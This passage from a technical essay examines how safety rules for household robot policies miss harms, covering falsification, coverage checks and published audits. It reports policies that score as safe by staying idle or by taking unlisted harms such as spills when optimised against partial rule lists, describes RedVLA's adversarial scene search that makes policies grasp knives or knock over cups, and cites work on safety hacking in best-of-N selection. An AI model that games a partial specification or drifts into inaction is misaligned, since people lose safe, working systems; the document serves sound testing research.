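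Distance is also continuous, so engineers cannot flip it like a true-or-false value. They have to choose how far to shift it, and their choice largely determines the measured coverage. In the earlier crossing of the desk, the five distance readings were 0.70, 0.35, 0.12, 0.21 and 0.60 m above the limit. If the engineers change one reading at a time to put the robot 10 cm closer to the person, the distance rule catches none of the five changes, which is 0% coverage. With a 30 cm shift it catches two (40%), and with a 75 cm shift it catches all five (100%).

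Many flips are physically impossible. A laptop cannot be wet at step 3 and dry at step 4, and a falling mug does not return to the gripper. A better change would make the laptop wet at some step and keep it wet to the end. Real accidents also change several signals together. A mug that falls on a keyboard alters force, position and wetness at once, but counting each flip separately treats these changes as unrelated.

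Software engineers have a related problem with mutants, copies of a program with a small deliberate change. Some mutants behave identically to the original, so no specification could reject them. *MutDafny* (2025) reports that the specifications of 794 programs rejected 82% of mutants on average. Of 284 surviving mutants that the researchers inspected by hand, 77 pointed to a weak specification, 157 were equivalent to the original, and 50 were inconclusive. An engineer who reviews uncaught flips for a robot should likewise expect many to be irrelevant.

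The choice of mutants seems to matter less in software than the choice of signals does in the desk example. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), which tests how completely language models describe what a program must achieve, uses 11 types of mutation, and leaving out any one of them changed the average completeness score for Python programs by at most 0.004. A program's outputs are fixed before anyone measures coverage, whereas in a household scene someone has to decide which quantities count as outputs.

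Engineers could avoid impossible flips by starting from whole bad outcomes. *SpecRL* (2026) does this for programs. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, and the completeness score is the share that the specification rejects. For the desk, a team might simulate six harmful runs, in which the robot hits the person, presses too hard on the desk, drops the mug, wets the laptop, wets the passport, or leaves the mug half over the edge. The three original rules reject the first three runs, so the score is 50%. This figure is easier to interpret than 60% of flips, but it depends on which harms the team thought of.

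A rule can also score well because its check shares an error with the system. Canedo found this in an air traffic simulator. A deliberate fault changed an aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank its holding pattern, the loop it flies while waiting, to 76% of the correct width. The test allowed an error of 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. According to Canedo, such a test scores perfectly on the published metrics of how well tests check results. Tests that took the expected value from the published flight procedure instead caught eight more of the module's 46 faults.

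The tilt rule could fail in the same way if *full* came from the robot's own camera. If the camera mistakes a full mug for an empty one, the policy may tip it, and the monitor will not apply the rule. In a clean run where the camera is right, the rule catches every excessive tilt the engineers insert. To find this weakness, they would have to alter what the camera reports as well as the angle of the mug.

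### Comparing the formulas with a simulator's signals

Every coverage check so far starts from a list of signals, and the easiest way to inflate the score is to delete signals from that list. A list that the specification's writers did not choose would help. SPECOLA, the tool by Mensah and Kress-Gazit that the robustness section drew on, can produce one for robot simulators.

The tool's "discover" command lists everything in the simulated scene that a formula can refer to. It groups entities into classes, such as robot, object and region, and shows each entity's measurable properties, with units where the simulator supplies them. The engineer writes STL formulas over these properties, and a "check" command confirms before the run that every name in a formula exists in the scene. The tool then computes robustness while the policy acts. It works with nine simulators and benchmarks, including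 LIBERO and RoboCasa. In tests on LIBERO, it lengthened each control step by about 18%.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit do not claim that SPECOLA measures completeness. But its list makes a crude coverage check possible, and the check proposed here is an inference from what the tool provides. Let D be the set of signals that the tool discovers and M the set that the formulas mention. The share of signals mentioned is

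|M ∩ D| / |D|

and the signals in D but not in M are the ones that no formula constrains. If a simulator exposed exactly the five desk signals, the share would be 3/5, or 60%. Deleting *laptop wet* from the specification's vocabulary would no longer help, because the simulator would still list it.

In one of their own examples, the robot has to put a black bowl in a drawer and close it. Their sample file contains four requirements: the drawer is closed, contact forces on the robot stay below 140 N, the torque commands to two wrist joints stay within 12 N m, and those to all seven joints stay within 80 N m. The discovered list also includes objects, but none of the four formulas refers to an object's properties. If these were the whole specification, the robot could tip the bowl over without violating it. The file is only meant to illustrate how to write formulas, but an engineer who compared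 its formulas with the discovered list would quickly see the gap.

For a real scene, the names of the unmentioned signals are more useful than the percentage. A simulator may list dozens of joint readings that need no rule, which makes the one signal that does need a rule hard to notice. It is more practical for the engineer to check which objects appear in no formula. The engineer should also use a list collected over whole runs, because some entries, such as contacts between the robot and other things, appear only when they occur.

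A formula can mention a signal and constrain it badly. In the memory management unit that Haedicke and colleagues studied, one output had its own property but scored 0%, because the property described only part of one class of behaviour. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that a robot rule was too strict when they applied the limit of 140 N to a task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. The policies OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 exceeded the limit in 42 of 49 and 47 of 50 successful runs, respectively, always while a finger was pressing the stove's button. A revised rule allowed forces up to 280 N as long as any force above 140 N fell back within half a second, and violations dropped to 15 and 12 runs. Both versions of the rule mention the same signal, so the crude check gives them the same score.

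The comparison also covers only what the simulator models, so it cannot reveal a missing rule about coffee if the simulator does not model liquid. The HAZOP worksheet can expose this kind of gap. For each hazard on the worksheet, an engineer can look for a signal that would reveal it, and then for a formula that uses the signal. One simulator may have no signal for "coffee runs into the laptop", while another may have a signal that no formula uses. Writing a rule can fix the gap only in the second case.

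### Coverage in recent robot testing

Several robot-testing papers from 2025 and 2026 report coverage, but most measure how thoroughly the tests explore the robot's behaviour. *VLAMotor* (2026), for example, generates test scenes for vision-language-action models. With the same number of tests, it improved "trajectory coverage" by 18.93% over an earlier tool, VLATest, which means its tests led the robot through a wider range of movements. Tests could cover every possible movement and still miss the wet laptop if no rule covers it.

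The term "specification coverage" has a second meaning. *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the share of an STL specification that a set of tests exercises, which is closer to a vacuity check. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) judges tests by inserting faults into control models for cars and aircraft and counting a fault as detected only if it makes the system violate a given STL property. With a large enough set of tests, the same experiment could help judge the properties, since a harmful fault that never causes a violation points to a missing property.

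Few researchers have designed such faults specifically for robots. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) found only two earlier approaches for robot programming languages. In one, tests detected about 41% of 1,260 faults inserted into a robot software package.

The closest robot counterpart to flipping signals is fault injection in a simulator, because the simulator works out the physical consequences. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) collected reports of robot safety failures and turned them into eight kinds of fault, including shifting an object, changing its friction, overriding a gripper command and delaying one arm. Their software checks before a test that the fault makes sense for the task and that the simulator can carry it out, and checks afterwards that the fault occurred. These checks rule out most of the impossible flips.

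The researchers applied the faults to two policies on six tasks. Every repetition of their main experiment included all 74 admissible combinations of task, policy and fault, and 63 of these combinations produced valid evidence. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but violated a safety rule. Including all 74 combinations means that the tests covered the researchers' own list of faults. It does not measure how much harm the safety rules cover, because a run in which a fault caused harm that no rule describes would count as safe. Testing the rules would require people to watch the runs that passed and count the harmful ones.

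*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that checks for gaps in its hazard templates while the robot is in use. Its developers wrote the templates from ISO 13482. Before the robot carries out a command, the software compiles a report of possible hazards and tries to match each one to a template. If a hazard has no template, the software marks it "unbound" and prompts the user to write one. If a user asks for coffee beside a laptop, for example, the software might prompt them to add a rule about spills, but only if the hazard report mentions spills.

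## What falsification shows when the specification is incomplete

Coverage checks examine the rules, while falsification takes the rules as given and tests the policy. Software runs the policy in one simulated scenario after another, searching for a run that violates a rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this search from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur. In all three, a failure means a violation of the specification, so a spill that no rule forbids does not count as a failure, whichever scenarios the engineers choose.

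### The search loop

Engineers first decide what may vary between scenarios. At the desk, this could be where the person sits, where the laptop lies, how full the mug is and how bright the room is. The falsifier then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a scenario.
2. Run the policy in it and record the trajectory.
3. Compute the robustness of the specification on that trajectory.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and output the scenario as a counterexample. Otherwise, use the number to choose the next scenario, until the budget of runs is gone.

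Suppose an early version of the desk policy passes the person with a margin of 30 cm. The falsifier moves the chair 10 cm closer to the robot's route, and the margin falls to 21 cm. It keeps moving the chair the same way, and after three more runs it finds a counterexample, a scenario in which the margin is −2 cm because the arm came within 48 cm of the person.

A search needs a way to escape scenarios where every small change increases the margin but a violation exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing makes a random change to the scenario and always keeps it if robustness falls. If robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a setting that controls how readily the search accepts such increases. With β = 10, a change that adds 10 cm of margin has a 37% chance of being kept. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts robustness from the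 scenario, then uses it to choose the most promising scenario to try next. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, warn that such models can do much worse when the specification is complex.

Mixed units can also skew the search, because the robustness of two requirements joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins, regardless of units. With margins of 0.2 m and 6 N, the search works on distance alone until the force comes within 0.2 N of its limit. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy that computes robustness separately for each quantity and uses an algorithm to choose which one to reduce in each round.

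### Why the search gets no signal from a spill

A spill that does not change distance, force or grip does not change the robustness score either. The falsifier may produce spills by chance, but the score does not guide it towards them, and it does not stop when one happens.

Following the score can even lead the search away from spills. If the arm comes closest to the person on the side of the desk away from the laptop, the falsifier will concentrate its runs there. If the furniture were arranged differently, the same search might cause more spills than random testing would.

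Falsification is useful for discovering previously unknown failure modes, as Corso and colleagues say, but these are unknown ways of breaking a known rule. A falsifier could discover that glare from a window makes the arm swing towards the person, which the engineers might never have guessed, but not that coffee damages laptops. A better search algorithm would not change this, because the score does not account for that damage. The engineers would have to add a formula, such as the earlier limit on tilt and acceleration, or have the falsifier search for high values of a simulator's damage score.

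### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose the engineers test the final policy in 300 scenarios, drawn independently and at random from the situations they expect in the office. The closest the robot comes to the person is 0.7 m, the largest force is 14 N, and it never drops the mug. The software reports "no counterexample", although the robot spills coffee on the laptop in 60 of the runs.

That result supports a definite claim. If the policy violates the specification with probability p in a random scenario, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

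(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true violation rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty batches of 300 runs would be free of violations. More generally, N clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the violation rate p, which statisticians call the rule of three. It holds because (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−pN) for small p, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs.

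Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality. With no failures in N runs, the upper limit on the failure probability is the value of p for which 2exp(−2Np²) equals 0.05. For 300 runs, that is 7.8%. This bound is looser because it doesn't use the fact that there were no failures.

None of this arithmetic involves the spills. The software would have reported the same thing, with the same 1% bound, if the policy had soaked the laptop in all 300 runs or in none. The relation between the two rates is

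P(harm) = P(harm and violation) + P(harm and no violation) ≤ P(violation) + P(harm and no violation)

The clean runs limit P(violation) to about 1%. They do not limit P(harm and no violation), which is 60/300, or 20%, in this sample. Without a separate check for harm, the only upper bound on the total probability of harm is 100%.

Formal verification would not help with the second term either. Manganaris and colleagues count falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification, which aims to prove that a policy satisfies its specification. A complete proof for the desk policy would lower the bound on P(violation) from 1% to zero, but the robot would still spill coffee in a fifth of its deliveries.

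Watching the recordings would help. If 20% of the passing runs contain a spill, the chance that 14 randomly chosen recordings show none is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so an engineer would almost certainly find the problem within half an hour. Ruling out rarer harm takes longer. The rule of three also applies to human review, so 300 recordings with no harm put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harm, assuming the reviewer recognises every harmful run. If they notice only half of them, the bound is about 2%, and if the camera never shows the laptop, the recordings provide no bound.

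### When each scenario depends on the last

The rule of three raises (1 − p) to the 300th power, which is valid only if every run has the same chance of a violation regardless of the results of the other runs. An adaptive falsifier breaks this condition by design, because it uses each result to choose the next scenario.

Suppose 5% of all scenarios lead to a violation. With independent random draws, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.95³⁰⁰, about two in ten million. Now suppose a falsifier starts at random and moves toward scenarios with smaller safety margins, but from half of all starting points it gets stuck trying minor variations of one harmless scene. It then reports "no counterexample" half the time. An engineer who applied the rule of three to 300 such clean runs would conclude that the violation rate was below 1% when it was 5%.

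A clean result from a good adaptive search may still be better evidence than a clean random sample, because the search can reach rare violations that 300 random draws would miss. But nobody can express the strength of that evidence as a percentage without knowing how often the search gets stuck. The violations a search finds also don't show how often violations occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsifiers tend to converge on a single failure, so 50 counterexamples from one search may all show the same problem.

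Engineers who want both a directed search and a rate can use importance sampling. They draw scenarios from a known distribution q and weight each result by p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution in real use. Suppose a third of the mugs in the 300 runs were full, and all 60 spills came from those 100 runs. In an office where 90% of the mugs are full, each full-mug run should count 0.9 ÷ ⅓ = 2.7 times, so the estimated spill rate is 60 × 2.7 / 300 = 54%. No run has a weight above 2.7, so the violation rate in the office could be up to 2.7 times the rate in the test, which raises the upper bound on violations from about 1% to about 2.7%.

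*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method that estimates the failure probability and also finds individual failures and the most likely ones. Like the other methods, it estimates how often the policy violates whatever specification the engineers supply.

### In defence of falsification

Engineers still have reason to falsify a policy, however many rules the specification is missing. Each counterexample gives them a specific scenario they can replay, in which the policy does something they had already decided it should not do. If the behavior turns out to be harmless, like the 23 N press on the desk, they have learned that a rule is too strict.

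Every counterexample to the desk list is also a counterexample to any longer list that keeps the same three rules, but a run that passes may fail when another rule is added. If the engineers saved the full simulator states of the 300 runs, they can add G ¬wet(laptop), which requires that the laptop never be wet, rerun the monitor on the recordings and find 60 violations in a few seconds, but if they saved only distance, force and grip, they have to repeat all the simulations.

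A pass is also sound if the engineers state it in full: in 300 independent scenarios drawn from this distribution, the policy broke none of these three rules, and nobody checked for spills. It becomes misleading when someone shortens it to "the robot passed its safety tests". I think this defence answers the charge that falsification is worthless, but it depends on whoever writes the summary to include those limits.

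### RedVLA: a search aimed at physical harm

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a falsifier for household manipulation that searches for scenes in which a policy causes physical harm. It takes a task from the LIBERO collection, keeps the instruction unchanged and adds one object, such as a knife, a wine bottle or a book. Each scene targets one violation chosen in advance, and the task must remain possible.

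The software first runs a policy in the original scene and records where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it jitters up and down. It puts the new object in one of those places and runs the policy again. If the target violation does not occur, it moves the object about a centimetre towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or, for violations that involve grasping, towards the point where the gripper closed. It repeats this up to ten times.

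The researchers made 135 scenes in four categories of harm and tested six policies. The table shows how often the search triggered the target violation in the weakest case, OpenVLA, and the strongest, π0.5. The percentages are calculated from the published results for each group of scenes, with every scene weighted equally.

| Category | Example of a violation | Scenes | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
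| Resource damage | hitting a wine bottle | 51 | 93% | 97% |
| Dangerous item misuse | picking up a knife | 38 | 87% | 95% |
| Robot damage | touching a blade with the arm | 41 | 86% | 97% |
| Environmental harm | putting a book on a lit stove | 5 | 28% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues report averages of 64.9% for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5. These averages weight ten groups of scenes equally, although the largest group has 35 scenes and several have only three. Weighting by scene raises OpenVLA's figure to about 87%. Attacks on OpenVLA failed mainly on violations that need two events in order, such as turning on the stove and then putting a bottle on it, which OpenVLA often could not complete.

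These are success rates for a search, so they do not estimate how often the policies cause harm in ordinary use. In the original scenes, π0 caused a violation in 0.5% of runs, compared with 93.2% under the search. Replaying the finished scenes also gives lower rates. In a separate test, a single run triggered the target violation between 46% and 71% of the time, even on the policy for which the software had tuned the scene. Still, the violations also occurred on a physical arm. With a knife lying on the target object or cups standing in the way, π0 and π0.5 grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

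RedVLA's scoring omits many side effects. Zhang and colleagues list mugs, milk and bottled water as objects that may spill, but none of their predicates detects a spill, and Peng and colleagues classify the benchmark's physics as rigid-body only. RedVLA could put a laptop in the robot's path and, with a suitable predicate, count a collision with it, but it could not count coffee spilled into the keyboard. It also scores each scene only on its target violation, so a robot that avoids the knife but smashes a plate counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their predefined predicates, objects and violations limit the risks they can uncover.

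They also used the unsafe runs to train a guard that halts the robot when it predicts a violation. The guard cut the search's success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks like those in its training data, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new tasks. Training and testing used the same list of violations, so these results don't show whether the guard reduces harm outside that list.

### Choosing and training policies by the same list

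Reusing the list in this way is common. Peng and colleagues keep a demonstration for training only if it passes the monitor that later scores the policy, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes methods such as SafeVLA that build explicit safety constraints into training. Training against the list might increase unlisted harm rather than leave it unchanged.

That could happen at this desk because the mug has to pass through the 0.8 m gap between the person and the laptop. A policy that keeps the mug 0.5 m from the person as it crosses the gap takes it 0.3 m from the laptop, and one that keeps it 0.7 m from the person takes it 0.1 m from the laptop. If the engineers pick the policy with the highest robustness, they pick the one that carries the coffee closest to the laptop. Keeping the mug far from the person could therefore explain both the comfortable margin in the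 300 clean runs and the 60 spills.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a score that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a shared limited resource. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could raise its score by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase an attribute in the score, so the state would not be final.

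One of their examples is a video recommender with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100, and the person values the sum of the attributes. An equal split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the score counts only two attributes and the others can fall to zero, the optimum gives those two 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. When attributes can fall far enough below zero, the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction eventually makes it impossible or bad.

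Two assumptions limit what this implies for safety rules. The first is that the score always rewards more of each listed attribute, but a pass-or-fail rule gives no credit for distance beyond 0.5 m. Training on robustness therefore fits this assumption better than training on verdicts. The second is a trade-off between listed and unlisted attributes. If the mug has a lid, the robot can keep any distance from the person without endangering the laptop. And if clumsy policies tend both to hit things and to spill, rejecting those that hit things will reduce spills too.

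*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also sets out a guarantee in the other direction. If the score and the true value of a policy differ by at most ε for every policy, then choosing the policy with the best score loses at most 2ε of true value, because the score can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. But ε has to cover every policy that the optimisation could reach, so a small error on the policies tested so far does not establish the guarantee. For the desk policy, the list implies that 100% of runs are safe and the true figure is 80%, so ε is at least 20 percentage points.

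A complete list of attributes might not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and finds conditions under which a score can lead to catastrophe even though it includes everything people care about.

The nearest experiment concerns language models. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, had a model write up to 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. A safety filter discarded the answers it judged unsafe, a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the rest, and a separate classifier judged whether that answer was unsafe. Going from one candidate to 256 raised the share of unsafe choices from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8% with another. The candidates and the filter were the same, so the difference came from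 how the reward models ranked the unsafe answers the filter had missed.

Their theory also covers a robot that generates N independent candidate motions, discards those that violate a rule and executes the fastest one left. Suppose 1% of the candidates pass every rule but spill the coffee, and these are faster than all the safe ones. The robot then spills the coffee with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. If the safe motions were faster, more candidates would make a spill less likely. Picking at random among the motions that pass would not favour spills, so keeping every demonstration that passes a monitor is probably less risky than ranking policies by a score.

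No direct test on robots seems to exist. Such a test would compare two versions of a policy, one selected or trained against a partial list and one not, by counting the harm outside the list that each causes. People would have to count that harm from the recordings, or researchers could withhold some rules from the training and use them only for scoring. The result could go either way, as it did for the two reward models.

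## What safety audits of manipulation policies have found

Several research teams have measured how often a policy completes its task but breaks a written rule while doing so. A score based only on success would not count these violations.

*Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a score can miss. In LIBERO, after a change of camera angle, the policy π0.5 dropped a black bowl it was supposed to move onto a plate, then picked it up again and finished the task. LIBERO counted the run as a success. The paper compares successful runs with and without changes like the new camera angle, using measures of movement rather than written safety rules. These measures include the length of the arm's path, how jerkily it moved and how much the gripper opened and closed. In some cases, models had similar success rates under the same change but moved quite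 differently. The dropped bowl shows up as jerk and extra gripper movement, but a harmless second attempt at a grasp could produce both as well.

### Four sets of rules

Four research teams wrote rules as formulas and counted violations. Earlier sections used the rules of three teams. The fourth team's paper, *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested language models that choose a robot's actions, such as "pick up the spoon", from a fixed menu. It did not test policies that move the robot's joints.

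| Team | Tasks | Tested | Rules | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO | 7 policies, 50 runs per task | 20 LTLf formulas | US guidance on workplace safety (OSHA) and food hygiene (FDA) |
| Fan and colleagues | 18 kinds of kitchen task in RoboCasa, 40 tasks in LIBERO | 24 policies, 22,500 runs | 8 families of STL formula | a standard for contact between robots and people, hardware limits, earlier benchmarks |
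| Peng and colleagues | 200 new household tasks in OmniGibson | 4 policies trained on the tasks and 3 untrained ones, over 23,000 runs | LTLf formulas for each of 6 task families | written for the tasks |
| Zhan and colleagues | 211 household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator | 9 models, 5 runs per task | temporal logic formulas | general safety rules, matched to the objects in each scene |

Zhan and colleagues also use a branching-time logic, computation tree logic (CTL). They merge the runs of a task into a tree and check it against formulas such as AG p, which requires p to hold at every step on every branch. The tree contains only the runs they sampled, and they acknowledge that the method can miss violations.

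A rule can be wrong for a particular task. Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so every successful run would violate a limit on tilt. Fan and colleagues therefore keep a registry that gives each task a set of tags. A rule applies only if the task has all the tags the rule requires and none of the tags that exclude it.

The registry prevents false alarms, but it also leaves gaps. The rule that the robot may not move any bystander object by more than 5 mm applied to only a third of the RoboCasa runs. For example, the rule is off for tasks tagged as moving a door or drawer, presumably because the contents move too. A robot opening a drawer can therefore push a glass along the counter without violating that rule. Some LIBERO tasks combine two jobs, and if either job excludes a rule, the rule is off for the whole run.

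The teams also define a dropped bowl differently. Huang and colleagues require every grasp to end in a real release, so a bowl that slips out of the fingers violates their rules. Peng and colleagues count an object as dropped only when it comes within 5 cm of the floor, so a bowl that lands upright on the table passes. Fan and colleagues check for slipping only while the gripper touches the object, so their slip rule stops applying once the bowl leaves the gripper. That rule recorded no violations in any of their LIBERO runs.

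### How often successful runs break a rule

All four teams found violations in runs that a success score would count as perfect. Three of them published figures from which one can work out the share of successful runs that broke at least one rule:

| Team | Tested | Successful runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 18 policies in LIBERO | 16–25% |
| Fan and colleagues | 9 policies in RoboCasa | 38–56% |
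| Peng and colleagues | 4 policies trained on the tasks | 6–21% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 9 models in AI2-THOR | 22–80% |

Huang and colleagues instead report violations per occasion when a rule applied. Successful runs had 0.7 to 4.1 violations per 100 such occasions, depending on the policy and simulator. The rate in failed runs was 1.7 to 7 times as high.

The percentages depend heavily on where the engineers set the limits. Fan and colleagues scored the same runs again with different thresholds:

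| Thresholds | LIBERO: successes that broke a rule | RoboCasa: successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (force 200 N, displacement 5 mm, tilt 15°) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| All limits relaxed (500 N, 50 mm, 30°, double the joint torque) | 2.4% | 19.0% |

So the same LIBERO recordings can support a finding that one success in three is unsafe or that one in forty is. The policies' ranking changes much less than these percentages, as long as the thresholds change by no more than a factor of about two. The figures are therefore more useful for choosing between policies than for judging whether any of them is safe.

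Many of the force violations were also brief. In at least half of the LIBERO runs that broke a force limit, the force never stayed above it for more than one control step, a twentieth of a second. Some of these peaks may be artefacts, because the simulator calculates contact forces once per step. When Fan and colleagues required the force to stay above the limit for two steps in a row, 64% of the force violations in LIBERO and 30% of those in RoboCasa disappeared, but 26–46% of the successful RoboCasa runs still broke some rule.

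Sometimes the problem may be the rule rather than the policy. In one RoboCasa task, which requires moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy violated a rule. The task may be impossible without a hard contact, or all the policies may have learned the same unsafe behavior. Violation counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a demonstration that completes the task within the rules would rule out the first.

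The violation rates reported by Peng and colleagues depend on how many easy tasks the benchmark includes. Most of the successes came from "clutter" tasks, in which the robot takes one object from a crowded table, and no policy broke a rule on these. On the tasks in their original form, the trained version of π0 succeeded 192 times and violated a rule in 30 of those runs, or 16%. Without the clutter tasks, it had 58 successes and the same 30 violations, or 52%. For π0.5, leaving out the clutter tasks raises the share from 6% to 20%.

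The clutter family also contains the 26 tasks in which the robot carries liquid. The trained policies made 1,560 runs on these tasks, with no recorded violations of the spill rule. This result is encouraging about large spills, but it doesn't show how often the robot spilled less than the rule's 15% limit.

### Policies that look safe because they do nothing

A robot that never moves violates none of Peng and colleagues' rules, and some real policies were nearly as inactive. The three untrained policies completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, but 78–83% of their runs had no violations. In half to four-fifths of those violation-free runs, the arm never touched an object relevant to the task.

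Peng and colleagues therefore call a run "engaged" from the moment any part of the arm touches such an object. The overall violation rate is then a product:

P(violation) = P(engaged) × P(violation | engaged)

The table shows both factors for the three policies they tested before and after training. Some entries follow from the others by division.

| Policy | Engaged: before → after | Violations, all runs: before → after | Violations, engaged runs: before → after |
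|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 22% → 18% | 54% → 21% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 17% → 24% | 30% → 25% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 17% → 37% | 51% → 42% |

Training made SmolVLA more than twice as dangerous by the overall rate, but somewhat safer by the rate among engaged runs. An owner needs the overall rate to know how often something will go wrong, while someone comparing how carefully two policies handle objects needs the rate among engaged runs.

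Idleness is much less of a problem when the policies have been trained for the benchmark, unlike those above. Fan and colleagues tested only policies with such training and looked for failed runs without violations in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of their 81 combinations of a policy and a group of tasks, and in the worst combination such runs made up 7.2%.

Huang and colleagues found that less successful policies created more situations per run in which a violation could occur, because they retried grasps and bumped into things. But those situations involved fewer kinds of rule, since the policies never got to the later parts of the task.

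Asking a policy to be careful can push it towards inaction. Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt of a version of GR00T, NVIDIA's robot model. A long prompt that described eight kinds of hazard cut the success rate from 43.9% to 6.9%, but the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. A short prompt cut the success rate to 26.4% and the share of runs with a violation to 69.4%. The team considers this result exploratory, and a policy trained with such prompts might respond better.

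The models Zhan and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. Gemma 3 27B had the highest share of runs without a violation (77.3%) but the lowest success rate (30.5%), and only 15.6% of its runs succeeded without a violation. GPT-5.5 avoided violations in fewer of its runs (67.3%), but 51.7% of its runs succeeded without one.

### Whether better policies are safer

Huang and colleagues found that more successful policies committed fewer violations in LIBERO, where the correlation between success and violations per occasion was −0.99 across seven policies. In RoboCasa, whose tasks are longer and more varied, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that better policies are less safe. But that figure comes from five policies and is not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the team's statement that the most capable policies are often the least safe.

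There is better evidence that success rates can rise substantially without safety improving. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same GR00T model. Success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations stayed at about 5 per 100 occasions. Fan and colleagues compared five other policies in RoboCasa. Success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of runs without a violation ranged only from 49% to 52%.

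Violations are more common in longer tasks. In the RoboCasa runs of Huang and colleagues, the share with at least one violation rose from 12% for single-step tasks to 60% for the longest ones. Part of the increase is because longer tasks have more opportunities for violations, but violations per opportunity also roughly doubled.

How far these results carry over to real robots is uncertain. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real runs in 12 matched settings, with 30 runs of each kind per setting. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for the violation rate. A human operator judged the real runs and the monitor judged the simulated ones, so the mismatch could come from the physics or the judging. Fan and colleagues checked two of their eight families of rules on a small real arm and found violations in 4 of 26 successful runs. Successful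 runs on real robots can therefore include violations too, but simulated violation rates are not a reliable forecast of how often this happens.

### What the four lists leave out

The table compares the lists by the harm they address. For Zhan and colleagues, it gives the main examples in their paper.

| Harm | Huang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
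|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills | liquid must reach its container, once a transfer has begun | only a limit on tilt | loss above 15%, in 26 of 200 tasks | liquid near electronics |
| Breakage | lasting contact, slips, released objects that do not settle | force, displaced objects | objects that topple or fall to the floor | collisions |
| Heat | some unsafe uses of burners and appliances | omitted | omitted | metal in a microwave, a stove left on |
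| Contamination | handling ready-to-eat food after raw food | omitted | robot touches the food, in 26 tasks | no main example |
| Harm to people | omitted | omitted | omitted | no main example |
| State after the task | released objects settle, jammed doors return to a safe position | omitted | omitted | stove must be turned off |

Almost none of the audits' lists include harm to people, mainly because the simulated scenes contain no people. The machinery standards discussed earlier have the opposite emphasis, since ISO 12100 covers injury and excludes damage to property. If a robot satisfied one of these lists and met that standard, its owners would still need to check for hazards that neither covers, such as a spill on a passport.

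Only Zhan and colleagues have a rule that mentions both liquid and electronics. It forbids bringing the two close together, so a robot that carries the coffee past the laptop without spilling would also violate it. On the desk with the 0.8 m gap, the rule might leave no permitted route.

Even when two lists cover the same kind of harm, they can rate the same policies differently. Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues each tested OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos Policy on the 40 LIBERO tasks. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, all five policies had no violation in 77.1–78.4% of runs, although OpenVLA succeeded in 69% of its runs and each of the others in at least 93%. Under Huang and colleagues' rules, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 3% to 27% across the seven policies they tested, and it fell steeply as the success rate rose.

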